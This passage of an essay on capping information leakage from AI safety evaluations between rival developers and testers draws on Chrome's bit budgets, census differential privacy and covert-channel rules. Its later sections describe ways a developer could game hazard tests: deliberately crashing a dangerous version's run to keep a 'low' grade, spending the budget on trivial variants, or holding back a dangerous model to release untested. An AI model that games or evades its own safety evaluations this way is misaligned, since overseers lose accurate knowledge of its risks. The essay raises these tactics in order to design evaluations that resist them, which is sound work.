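The 2019 studies measured overfitting, so they don't show how much anyone learned about the questions. A rival that didn't care about its score could submit models designed to find out whether the test covered a certain kind of cyberattack, then release an ordinary model with an ordinary score. Comparing scores on old and new questions would reveal nothing unusual.

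Rivals trying to extract information could also avoid the similarity between models that seems to have protected ImageNet, by submitting models that differ in carefully chosen ways. AI agents make it much easier to write and submit many variants. The jump from 15,154 ARC Prize entries in 2025 to 98,208 in 2026, although spread over two contests, gives some idea of how quickly volumes can change.

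The guaranteed margin of error also depends on test size. ImageNet's usual test has 50,000 images, so 1,000 bits of feedback would widen the margin only to 8.3 points. Expert-written tests of dangerous skills are likely to be far smaller. With 100 questions, the same amount of feedback would leave no guarantee.

None of these leaderboards shows how much scores reveal about a model that its developer wants to keep secret. Most developers entered because they wanted people to see their results, and ARC Prize required contestants to publish their code. The experiments on estimating model size and predicting scores are better evidence on this question.

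Rivals have one advantage over Kaggle because they can agree to far fewer and coarser results. A monthly pass or fail for two years would release at most 24 bits. With 1,000 randomly drawn questions, the final score would be within about 10 points of the true score with 95% probability, even if the developer had used every bit to game the test.

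## Systems that have enforced disclosure limits

Engineers and officials outside AI have already set numerical limits on disclosure. The closest match to a disclosure budget for AI tests is in Google's Chrome browser, which kept a running total, in bits, of the information it released and stopped releasing more when the total got too high.

### A budget in bits

A company whose ads or buttons appear on thousands of websites can follow people from one site to the next. It usually does this with a third-party cookie, a small file that lets it recognise the same browser on each of those sites. To stop this tracking, browsers began storing data separately for each site a person visits. This also hindered less intrusive uses, such as limiting how often someone sees the same ad.

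Smith Barnes (2022), an engineer on the Chrome team, proposed a replacement called Shared Storage. A company could write to this store from any site, but only an isolated script could read it, and the script could send results out only through a few controlled interfaces. With one of these, Select URL, the company supplied a list of up to eight web addresses, its script picked one using the stored data, and the browser displayed that page in a *fenced frame*, an area that could not communicate with the site around it.

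The secret was whatever the company had stored about the person on other sites, above all their identity. If the person clicked on the content in the frame, the browser opened a new page, and that page could detect which address the script had picked. The *selectURL API Explainer*, Google's description of the design, shows how a company could abuse this by offering eight addresses ending in 000, 001 and so on up to 111, and having its script pick the one that matched the first three binary digits of the person's ID number.

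Chrome therefore assumed the worst. A choice among *n* addresses cost log₂ *n* bits, whatever the script did, so eight addresses cost 3 bits. This is the limit from counting the possible results, and Chrome could apply it automatically without inspecting the script or estimating a channel. Google's *Select URL overview* lists three budgets:

| Budget | Size | When Chrome charged it | When it refilled |
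|---|---|---|---|
| Each calling site, per day | 12 bits | When the person clicked through to a new page | 24 hours after each charge |
| Each calling site, per page load | 6 bits | When the script made a choice | At the next page load |
| All calling sites together, per page load | 12 bits | When a script made a choice | At the next page load |

A company that always offered eight addresses used up its daily budget after four clicks. After that, Chrome displayed the first address on the list regardless of the stored data. It still counted 1 bit against the budget if the person clicked on that page, probably because the page could detect that the company had used up its budget elsewhere.

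The daily budget was charged only after a click, because a fenced frame hid the choice until then. But Google allowed companies to use ordinary frames until at least 2026, and let them receive reports on individual views and clicks. Either could reveal the choice without a click to a new page, so Google added the page-load budgets as a temporary measure. Over time, these allowed much more disclosure than the daily budget, because a site got another 6 bits whenever the person loaded another page.

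### Failures, repeats and refills

If a script crashed, Chrome displayed the first address on the list, so that an error would look like an ordinary choice. At one point Chrome counted a crash as only 1 bit of disclosure, even when an ordinary choice among eight addresses counted as 3 bits. The developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, noticed that a script could exploit this by crashing on purpose whenever it would have selected the first address anyway.

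The smaller deduction for a crash would have let companies exceed the limit. With a 12-bit budget, a company that always offered eight addresses could have produced 10,704 different sequences of choices, or 13.4 bits, by making its script crash each time it wanted the first address. Deducting the full amount for every outcome allows four choices and 4,096 sequences, which is exactly 12 bits. Chromium's developers changed the code to deduct the full amount whether the script succeeded or failed.

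Chrome also blocked two leaks that the charge did not cover. A script could have leaked information through its running time, so Chrome handed over the frame immediately and had the frame wait for the result. A company could also have nested frames and added 3 bits to the address at each level, so Chrome blocked Select URL inside nested fenced frames.

The company might need to check in several places on a page whether a visitor belonged to the test group or the control group of an experiment. From late 2024, it could name its query, and Chrome deducted from the page-load budgets only for the first query with that name on a page. Karlin (2024), another engineer on the project, explained that each repeat returned the same information.

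The exemption for repeated queries was safe only because Chrome stored the first answer. If Chrome had run the script again, the script could have used the first query to reveal three digits of an ID number and the second to reveal the next three. Chrome instead returned the stored choice without rerunning the script, so ten uses of one query name could produce no more distinct outcomes than one use. The exemption covered only repeats on the same page load, and the documentation does not extend it to the daily budget.

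The daily refill was a bigger concession. One day's 12 bits can distinguish 4,096 people, and about 33 bits can give everyone on Earth a different number. At 3 bits per click, a site could collect 33 bits in 11 clicks and finish on the third day. It would have to recognise the person on each visit to combine the bits, but it could do that with its own cookie.

The budget thus limited the rate of leakage but not the lifetime total. A company could use up to 4,380 bits a year on one person. Smith Barnes explained the need for resets when describing another of Shared Storage's exits, which released noisy totals. She wrote that without periodic resets the store would become "useless over time", and that Select URL's budget would be reset in the same way.

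A rate limit can still be useful against mass tracking. Most people don't click on one company's content 11 times in three days, so the company could identify a few frequent clickers much sooner than it could identify everyone else. The limit gives less protection to a single valuable secret that an observer is willing to pursue for months.

Chrome did at least prevent companies from saving up bits or timing requests around a reset, by calculating the remaining budget as 12 bits minus everything charged in the previous 24 hours. If it had refilled the budget every midnight, a company could have used 12 bits just before midnight and another 12 just after.

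### Limiting reports by channel capacity

Another Chrome interface, Attribution Reporting, reported to advertisers when someone who had seen or clicked on an ad later bought something. Its draft specification, the Web Platform Incubator Community Group's *Attribution Reporting*, did limit how much information these reports could carry, measured as channel capacity.

An advertiser could choose how many reports it wanted for each ad, how many codes each report could use (for different types of purchase, say) and how many time windows it could fall in. These choices determined the number of possible outcomes, *N*, including no report at all. To add noise, the browser sometimes replaced the true outcome with one picked at random from the full list. If ε sets the amount of noise, as in differential privacy, the probability that the reported outcome was false was

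*p* = (*N* − 1) / (*N* − 1 + e^ε)

The browser then calculated the capacity in bits:

capacity = log₂ *N* − *h*(*p*) − *p* log₂(*N* − 1)

Here *h*(*p*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, which is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). The first term is the number of bits without noise, and the other two subtract the bits lost to noise. If the result exceeded the limit, the browser did not register the ad for these reports.

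Suppose an advertiser wants at most one report, with one of eight codes and one of three time windows. There are 24 possible reports, or no report at all, so *N* is 25. Without noise, the capacity is 4.64 bits. If half of the outcomes are false, it falls to 1.35 bits.

This is Shannon capacity, so it understates how much a report can improve an observer's guess. Even when half of the reported outcomes are false, a report raises the chance of guessing right from 4% to 50% for an observer who considers all 25 outcomes equally likely. The maximal leakage is therefore log₂ 12.5, or 3.64 bits, well over twice the capacity. The gap almost disappears when false outcomes are rare. If 1% are false, the capacity is 4.52 bits and the maximal leakage is 4.63 bits.

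A message on Chromium's developer list puts Chrome's limits at 11.5 bits for each ad a person clicked and 6.5 bits for each ad they only viewed. An advertiser could choose more codes with fewer time windows, or more reports with fewer codes, as long as the total stayed within the limit. At first, Chrome rejected over-limit settings without telling the advertiser, which made lost data hard to explain. The developers then proposed a debugging report that would identify the cause.

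Each new click or view brought a new allowance, so the interface also needed limits on repetition. Chrome allowed each company only one reporting address per advertising site per day, so a company could not get around the limits by switching between its own web addresses. A website could ask the browser to delete its stored data, but the browser kept the records of what the site had already used because, according to the specification, deleting them would let a site reset its limits "at will". False reports also counted towards the limits. Because a false report belonged to no real purchase, the browser counted it against every website the ad might have led to.

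### Why Google retired both interfaces

Select URL and Attribution Reporting were part of Privacy Sandbox, Google's programme to replace third-party cookies. On 22 April 2025, Google announced that it would keep those cookies in Chrome, according to MarTech's *Google's Privacy Sandbox*. On 17 October, Chavez (2025) announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that Google would retire both interfaces, citing low adoption and industry feedback about their expected value. Britain's competition regulator released Google from its Privacy Sandbox commitments the same day, according to AdExchanger's *Google Pulls The Plug On Topics, PAAPI*.

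The interfaces were running on a large share of the web despite their "low adoption." Smith Barnes (2025), in *Intent To Deprecate and Remove*, reported that Select URL was still in use on 4.51% of page loads, down from a peak of 6.24%. Lin (2025), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, gave a figure of about 20% for Attribution Reporting. In both cases, a small number of advertising companies accounted for most of the use because their scripts appear on so many sites.

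Both notices say the interfaces were removed mainly because advertisers could still do the same work with third-party cookies and most other browser makers had shown no interest in adopting them. Neither notice mentions any failure of the bit accounting. Companies that could track people freely with cookies had little reason to accept a budget of 12 bits a day, and the budget did little to protect people whose cookies already identified them.

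Google deprecated both interfaces in Chrome 144 and planned to remove them in Chrome 150. In June 2026, its engineers proposed slowing the removal by first making all calls fail and then replacing the code with an empty shell in Chrome 152. Google's *Chrome 153* (2026), the release notes for the September version, still describes both as "planned for deprecation and removal".

### One bit per second

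In the 1980s, the US Defense Department published limits on leakage for computers that handled both secret and less secret files. The National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books* dates the original version of its evaluation criteria to August 1983. The department adopted them as a standard in December 1985.

The criteria include *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. A *covert channel* is a way for a program to pass on information in violation of the system's security rules. For example, a program that can read secret files could fill a shared disk to signal a 1 or leave space to signal a 0, and a program that can't read those files could check the free space every second. To earn the higher security ratings, a developer had to search for such channels and measure or estimate how fast each could carry information.

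The guideline gives three thresholds:

| Rate | Guidance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | Too high for a secure system | Many computer terminals of the time ran at about this speed |
| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings | Slowing such channels further could cost a lot in performance |
| Above 1 bit per 10 seconds | The system should be able to record its use, where possible | Administrators could then detect serious leaks and respond |

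One bit per second is 86,400 bits a day, or 7,200 times Chrome's daily budget for one site. At that rate, a program would need almost seven hours to send a page of 3,000 characters, but it could send a 56-bit encryption key, the standard length at the time, in under a minute. The guideline may have been reasonable for large collections of documents, but it did little to protect short secrets. Its thresholds were based on the speed of terminals and the drawbacks of slowing down a computer, and had little to do with how much damage a given number of bits could cause.

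Slowing a covert channel only took some of the computer's performance away from honest users, whereas reporting a test score in less detail removes some of what the tester wanted to know. Recording use below the forbidden level could be easier to apply to test scores, since keeping a log of releases takes almost no effort.

### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau must publish detailed population figures, but the law forbids it to disclose individual answers. In the censuses from 1990 to 2010, it protected people mainly by swapping some records between places. For 2020 it switched to differential privacy, as the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) set out the algorithm, which added noise to the figures and tracked the total privacy loss, ε.

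The Bureau chose the size of this budget by trial. It published test versions of the 2010 figures with different amounts of noise so that data users could check whether they were good enough for drawing electoral districts. The next-to-last budget came out of more than 600 experimental runs, according to the Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget* (2021). The California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy* gives the accuracy target for those runs. In places with at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within five percentage points of its share in the original count at least 95% of the time.

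An internal committee made the final choice in June 2021, after another round of comments. The budget had more than quadrupled since the first tests:

| Version | ε for people | ε for housing | Total ε | Largest factor by which the odds could shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four test releases, 2019–2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90 |
| Test release, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 200,000 |
| Final setting, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | 330 million |

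The last column is e^ε, the largest possible shift in the odds, leaving aside a tiny chance that the guarantee fails. The small-looking increase in ε from 12.2 to 19.61 raised this limit about 1,650-fold.

In its announcement, the Census Bureau (2021) listed five kinds of comments that had influenced the decision, all of them requests for more accurate or less biased figures. Most of the extra budget went to counts of total population and of race and ethnicity for areas larger than a single block. The Bureau turned down requests for nearly perfect figures for individual blocks because such figures would have made it impossible to protect anyone's answers.

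Critics objected both that the Bureau was adding too much noise and that it was adding too little. Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy on the redistricting data, claiming it would make the numbers inaccurate. The government's reply, *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Supplement* (2021), cited researchers at Boston University and Tufts University who had found that states could still draw districts of balanced population and detect racially polarised voting. The Bureau went ahead despite the lawsuit. Steven Ruggles, a demographer at the University of Minnesota, had complained about the accuracy of earlier versions. When the final ε came out, he told News Center Maine that the inventors of differential privacy would regard such a high value as "pointless".

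Ruggles had a point about the formal guarantee, which can't by itself rule out revealing everything the redistricting data record about a person. Those data cover race, ethnicity and whether the person is old enough to vote, which makes 252 combinations, or 8 bits. Converted to maximal leakage, a budget of ε = 19.61 allows up to 28 bits about one person. But the guarantee adds up the worst case over a very large number of published figures, and an observer might learn far less in practice, so a high ε does not show that the data are unsafe.

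Wang (2026), in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, reported that a new order banned the Census Bureau from using statistical noise to protect privacy. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reported that Bureau officials later conceded the ban would make it impossible to publish some data. Because the Bureau must still protect people's answers, it may have to publish less without noise. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warned that this could affect the American Community Survey, a major source for research on health policy.

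### Who chose the numbers

In each of these cases, a single authority set the limit. Google chose 12 bits, the Defense Department chose one bit per second, and a committee inside the Census Bureau chose a privacy-loss budget of 19.61. Other people could comment, sue or stop using the system, but none could veto the limit. The authority could also change its mind later, as Google did when it kept third-party cookies.

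The authorities also faced a simpler problem than two rivals would. Chrome protected users' information from advertisers but had no reason to hide the advertisers' scripts from users. The Census Bureau protected people's answers and published its algorithm. Neither had to find a limit that protected two secrets at once, or persuade a competitor that its software was counting correctly.

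## How two parties could agree on a total limit

Two rivals would have to negotiate a limit, and no published AI evaluation has involved such a negotiation. The mathematics, together with experience from systems outside AI, is enough to outline how an agreement could work and what problems it would face.

### Current redaction terms

AI companies now protect their secrets from outside evaluators mainly by negotiating over access and redactions. In October 2026, Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions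 within categories fixed in advance and decides what falls within them.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

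Terms differ between engagements, even when the two organisations are the same. Anthropic could have vetoed all of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it redacted nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies, and each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose about it.

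OpenAI made its own arrangements in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff can request more access as they work and that OpenAI decides each request. OpenAI can also ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

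Apollo Research's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI request the redaction of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the deal.

These arrangements all assume that the company trusts the evaluator. The evaluator's staff see a great deal, and the terms mostly cover what reaches everyone else. The terms classify information by type instead of counting how much is released, and often someone at the company reads the text and decides what can be released. Two rivals would not let each other's staff in. They would also have reason to avoid case-by-case decisions, because a decision based on a secret can reveal it.

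### What the agreement would have to settle

Each side would first list what it wants to hide and what a rival would gain from learning it. In leakage analysis, this means choosing its gain functions. A developer might most want to hide its training methods, and a tester the kinds of attack its questions cover.

The two sides would not have to show each other these lists, because a limit on maximal leakage covers every gain function that has no negative payoffs. This is useful because the lists themselves reveal information. For example, a developer who asks for special protection for its architecture hints that the architecture is unusual.

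The two parties would need a shared list of the facts the test is supposed to reveal. If the test is meant to find out whether a model can help with cyberattacks, the developer cannot expect to keep the answer secret.

The private lists would also show which secrets a budget cannot protect by itself. For example, revealing a model's rough size can take as little as 2.7 bits, and any useful series of tests will release more than that. To protect a secret this small, the developer has to control what the test measures, for instance by inspecting the scoring code.

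Next, the parties would agree on a fixed list of possible outputs, including those for blocked results and tests that never ran, and keep the release time and file size the same whatever the result. Both sides can read the short piece of code that controls what leaves the enclave while the tester keeps its questions hidden.

I think counting possible results is the best measure for the binding limit. It often overstates the leakage, but the parties can apply it without agreeing on a channel or a prior, and without trusting each other's code. If the enclave adds noise and both sides can read the noise probabilities in the code, they can safely lower the leakage figure to account for that noise.

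The model secret and the test secret need separate limits, because the same release can reveal more about one than the other. Suppose the enclave sends detailed grades to the tester and tells the developer only whether the tester approved the model. The grades then count against the limit on the model secret, while only the approvals count against the limit on the test secret.

Both sides would then keep a copy of a ledger with a running total for the whole series of model versions, since resetting the total is safe only when the new secrets are unrelated to the old ones. The 2026 pilot's procedure already required both parties to approve the code before anything ran, so either party could refuse to approve the next round unless the two copies matched. Keeping two copies also prevents either party from restoring an old copy to regain bits it has already used.

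Finally, they would have to decide in advance what happens when the total reaches the limit, because once it does, each side would know which answer suits it.

### A worked ledger

Suppose a developer plans six versions of a model, and a tester wants to grade each one in four hazard areas, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Each grade is low, medium or high, which counts as 1.58 bits, so the 24 grades add up to 38 bits. If the tester can also report "inconclusive", each grade counts as 2 bits and the total rises to 48, even if the tester never uses that option.

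The parties could halve the first figure with a rule much like Blum and Hardt's Ladder. For each area, the enclave would report only the highest band that any version has reached so far. The grades could then never fall, so the numbers of low, medium and high grades would determine the whole sequence of six. There are 28 such sequences, so each area leaks at most log₂ 28, or 4.81, bits, and the four areas together leak at most 19.2 bits.

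| Rule for the grades | Possible sequences per area | Limit for four areas |
|---|---|---|
| Three bands in any order | 729 | 38.0 bits |
| Three bands or "inconclusive", in any order | 4,096 | 48 bits |
| Bands can only rise | 28 | 19.2 bits |
| Bands can only rise, with at most one "inconclusive" per area | 154 | 29.1 bits |
| Bands can only rise, with any number of "inconclusive" | 688 | 37.7 bits |

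The last row shows that allowing "inconclusive" freely uses up nearly everything the parties saved by stopping grades from falling. Tests will still sometimes fail to run, so the parties would need another way to deal with failures. The enclave could rerun a failed test before it releases anything, provided that the release time is fixed. If the rerun also fails, the model would get a band the parties had agreed on in advance.

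If only the highest band is reported, a developer who adds good safeguards after a "high" grade gets no credit for them. The parties could schedule one fresh grade per area at the end of the series, which would add 6.3 bits.

The two parties should count the full 19.2 bits against the limit when they sign the agreement. If they instead counted bits as each grade came out, they would count 9.5 bits for an area that stayed "low" throughout, because each of its six grades could have been any of the three bands. That is about twice what the whole series can leak about that area.

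If either party may stop after any version, the number of possible records for the four areas rises from 614,656 to 871,140, which adds only half a bit to the limit. But that half bit is an average, and a developer who quits the week after finishing a new version may reveal more by leaving than any grade would have.

The limit on the test secret works differently, because the developer's feedback makes the grades less reliable. Suppose each area has 500 questions, drawn at random and separately from the other areas, and the developer sees every grade. Each grade has four possible outcomes, including "inconclusive", so five versions release 10 bits about an area before the last version is tested. By the union-bound formula, the guaranteed margin of error for the last score in that area widens from 6.1 percentage points to 10.3. For the guarantee to hold in all four areas at once with 95% probability,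 the margin would have to be 11 points.

On a hazard test, the developer benefits from a low score. If "high" starts at 70%, a model with a measured score of 65% could have a true score of 75%. The tester could start the "high" band ten points lower, but more harmless models would then get a bad grade. It could also restore the original margin by writing about 1,440 questions per area.

Telling the developer less uses less of the total limit. The tester still gets all its grades, but if it tells the developer only whether it approved each version, five versions release 5 bits and the margin is 8.5 points.

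The two sides would probably bargain over tables like this one instead of over bits. A developer who finds 19.2 bits too many could offer a single grade for the worst of the four areas, which would leak at most 4.81 bits. The tester would then have to decide whether it needs to know which area scored worst.

### Refusing a test that would reveal too much

A budget in bits does little to protect a secret the observer has already nearly guessed. A *knowledge threshold* instead limits how certain the observer can become.

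Mardziel's 2015 dissertation, *Modeling, Quantifying, and Limiting Adversary Knowledge*, develops thresholds for people who store their own personal data and let online services query it. Facts that are harmless separately can be revealing together. For example, postcode, birth date and gender were enough to identify 87% of Americans in the 1990 census. The user's software therefore tracks what a service could have inferred from all the answers so far. Before it answers another query, it considers every possible answer and refuses if any would make the service more certain about the user's data than the threshold allows.

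It has to consider every possible answer because a refusal that depends on the true answer reveals that answer. Suppose the observer in the pass/fail test starts with even odds, and the parties agree that the observer should never be more than 80% sure of the model's size. A pass would leave the observer 75% sure that the model is large, which is within the limit, but a fail would leave the observer 87.5% sure that the model is small, which exceeds it.

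Running the test, then releasing a pass but withholding a fail, would not hide the fail. The observer knows the rule, so it would treat every refusal as a fail and still be 87.5% sure.

Under Mardziel's approach, the enclave would refuse before running the test, because one of the two answers would break the limit. The refusal reveals nothing about the model, since the observer could have predicted it from the channel and the prior alone.

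Refusing the test outright is wasteful, since the model would have passed 60% of the time and a pass was acceptable. The enclave can instead add a little noise. If it flips one verdict in 12 at random, a fail leaves the observer exactly 80% sure, and the test can go ahead.

Refusals can safely depend on results that the observer has already seen. With a limit of 90% on the observer's confidence, the first test is acceptable without any noise. If the model passes, a second test is also acceptable, because a second pass would bring the observer's confidence to exactly 90%. If the model fails the first test, a second fail would bring it to 98%, so testing has to stop. The observer knows why testing stopped, so the refusal reveals nothing new.

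Case-by-case redaction is risky between rivals for the same reason. A company that reads a finding before deciding whether to hide it is using the first rule, which leaks information. Apollo's right to say that OpenAI declined to confirm something makes its reports more honest, but under a disclosure budget the parties would have to list "declined" as a possible outcome and count it toward the limit.

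### When both sides have something to hide

Mardziel also considers two parties who distrust each other and each have a secret. This case is difficult because what a result reveals may depend on what its recipient already knows.

Suppose two millionaires, Alice and Bob, each have a whole number of millions from one to ten, with every amount equally likely. Bob asks whether Alice has less than he does. If Bob has 5 million, the answer leaves at least four possibilities for her fortune. If he has 2 million and the answer is yes, he learns she has exactly 1 million. Alice can't tell whether the question is safe to answer, because that depends on Bob's fortune, which she doesn't know.

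The enclave knows both fortunes and could do the check for Alice. If it refused whenever an answer could leave Bob with only one or two possibilities for Alice's fortune, it would refuse only when Bob had 2, 3, 9 or 10 million. This would protect Alice, but she would learn from the refusal that Bob had one of those four amounts. To avoid this, the enclave has to make the same decision whatever Bob has, so it must reject a question that would usually have been harmless.

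Evaluations have the same problem, because how much a grade reveals about a model depends on the hidden questions. A check that uses those questions can therefore leak information about them through its refusals. Counting results avoids this, since the count is the same for every test and every model.

Thresholds also need a prior, and the two sides have reasons to disagree about it. The pass/fail test meets a 90% limit only if the observer's starting probability that the model is large is between 44% and 75%. A developer who wants fewer tests can argue that its rivals already know more than that, while a tester will probably argue that they know little. The two sides can't settle this by comparing their honest beliefs, because what a company thinks of its rival's model may also be secret.

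The parties could agree on a range of priors and refuse any test that would break the threshold for any of them. A wide range would rule out most useful tests, so I would use thresholds only for a few small secrets that the parties are willing to name, and keep the total in bits as the main limit. Mardziel describes his work as an initial exploration that needs more development before practical use. His software also has to approximate what an observer believes, but it never underestimates the risk.

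### Who should choose first

Both sides can influence how much leaks below the agreed limit. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) treats leakage as a game between an attacker who wants more of it and a defender who wants less. Suppose there are two attacks and two defences, and each defence works well against one attack and badly against the other. If either player always makes the same choice, the other can exploit it, so both do best by choosing at random, as in the game of matching pennies.

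How well a random defence works depends on whether the attacker can see the random choice. Reversing a verdict whenever a coin lands heads, for example, protects nothing if the attacker sees the coin. Alvim and colleagues study a program that checks passwords one piece at a time and stops at the first mistake, so the time it takes reveals how much of a guess was right. Always checking the whole password would prevent this leak but is slow. They found that checking the pieces in a random order that the attacker can't see is a good compromise.

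The order of play also matters. When the attacker moves first and the defender's choice stays hidden, the defender does better by choosing its probabilities after seeing the attacker's move than by randomly picking a complete plan beforehand. In ordinary game theory, the two methods work equally well.

For an evaluation, this suggests that both parties should commit before the enclave makes any random choices. The developer would submit its model, and the tester would submit its code and a large pool of questions. The enclave would then draw questions from the pool and generate any noise, using random numbers that neither side ever sees. Committing first would prevent the developer from tailoring its model to the questions drawn and the tester from tailoring its code to the noise.

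These games match this situation imperfectly because one player's gain is always the other's loss, whereas a developer and a tester can both lose from a wrong grade. Each party also attacks one secret and defends the other. These differences do not affect the counted limit, because it holds for the best strategy either side could find.

### Observers who pool their results

A developer may have agreements with several testers. If three of them each run the 19.2-bit series with different questions and then share their grades, they could learn up to 57.7 bits. A contract could forbid sharing, but the developer would have no way to check. It is safer to treat all the testers as one observer and divide a single total among them at the start.

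If the testers can agree on one joint test, releasing the same grades to all three reveals no more than releasing them to one.

The tester faces the reverse problem when several developers take the same test. Suppose ten developers take a 500-question test and each receives 10 bits of feedback before its last version. If they pool what they learn, the margin of error for the last score widens from 10.3 points to 27. Drawing separate questions for each developer keeps the margin at 10.3 points. But with four hazard areas, that takes 20,000 questions, which could be impractical if experts have to write them by hand.

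A rival's beliefs can also change because of information from outside the enclave, such as a developer cutting its prices or publishing a benchmark score. A total based on counting results still holds, because it limits how much the results can improve the rival's knowledge, whatever the rival knew before. With a knowledge threshold, the parties have to account for the news, and a test that was acceptable last month may no longer be.

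If a secret becomes fully public, refusing tests no longer protects it, so the parties can take it off the list. They should not subtract any bits from the running total, though, since earlier test results may also have revealed something about other secrets.

### When the budget runs out

The most serious objection is that the budget could run out just when a new model looks dangerous. A limit that prevented the parties from testing that model would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

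The two parties could reserve some bits for one emergency round, which either side could call after any of the six versions. With a pass or fail in each of the four areas, the round would have 16 possible results. Including the case where neither side calls it, there are 97 possible outcomes, or 6.6 bits. Adding the 19.2 bits for the regular grades would bring the total limit to about 26 bits.

A reserve can run out too, and the parties might then negotiate an extra test. But a developer who has tested its model privately will be more willing to agree if it expects to pass. The tester would be right to see a refusal as a bad sign, so the negotiation would leak information much as withholding a failing result does. The parties would do better to write the rule for extra tests into the original agreement and count a refusal as one of the outcomes.

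The two parties could also send the full details to someone they both trust. Transluce's agreement does something similar within one company. The public will get an edited report, while a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Two rival companies might accept a regulator in this role, but rival governments might not find anyone they both trust.

The rule for what happens when the bits run out also creates incentives. If the developer may then release new models untested, it has a reason to use up the bits quickly. It could submit five trivial variants of an old model and hold back a dangerous one to release untested later. If the developer must instead stop releasing models, a tester that competes with it has a reason to waste bits on pointless tests.

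A schedule fixed in advance removes most of this temptation. It would set the number of rounds and what triggers them, such as the release of a new model to customers, so neither party could use up the other's allowance by asking for more rounds. Counting the whole series against the limit at signing also helps, because it leaves only the reserve to waste. Each party could have its own emergency round, which the other could not use. A reserve of 13.2 bits would be enough for both emergency rounds.

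Deliberate failures are harder to prevent. If a failed run leaves the previous grade in place, a developer could keep an old "low" by making a dangerous version crash, but if it counts as "high", a hostile tester could force that grade by writing code that crashes. Counting failed runs in full toward the limit, as Chrome eventually did, keeps the total from understating what was revealed, but does not show who caused the failures. In a rehearsal, the tester's code could run on a public model, as it did with GPT-2 in the 2024 pilot, and the developer's model could answer public questions. This would catch many accidental faults before any secrets were at risk. If a run still failed twice after that, the parties could repeat it with a fresh draw of questions in a slot that the schedule had already counted toward the limit.
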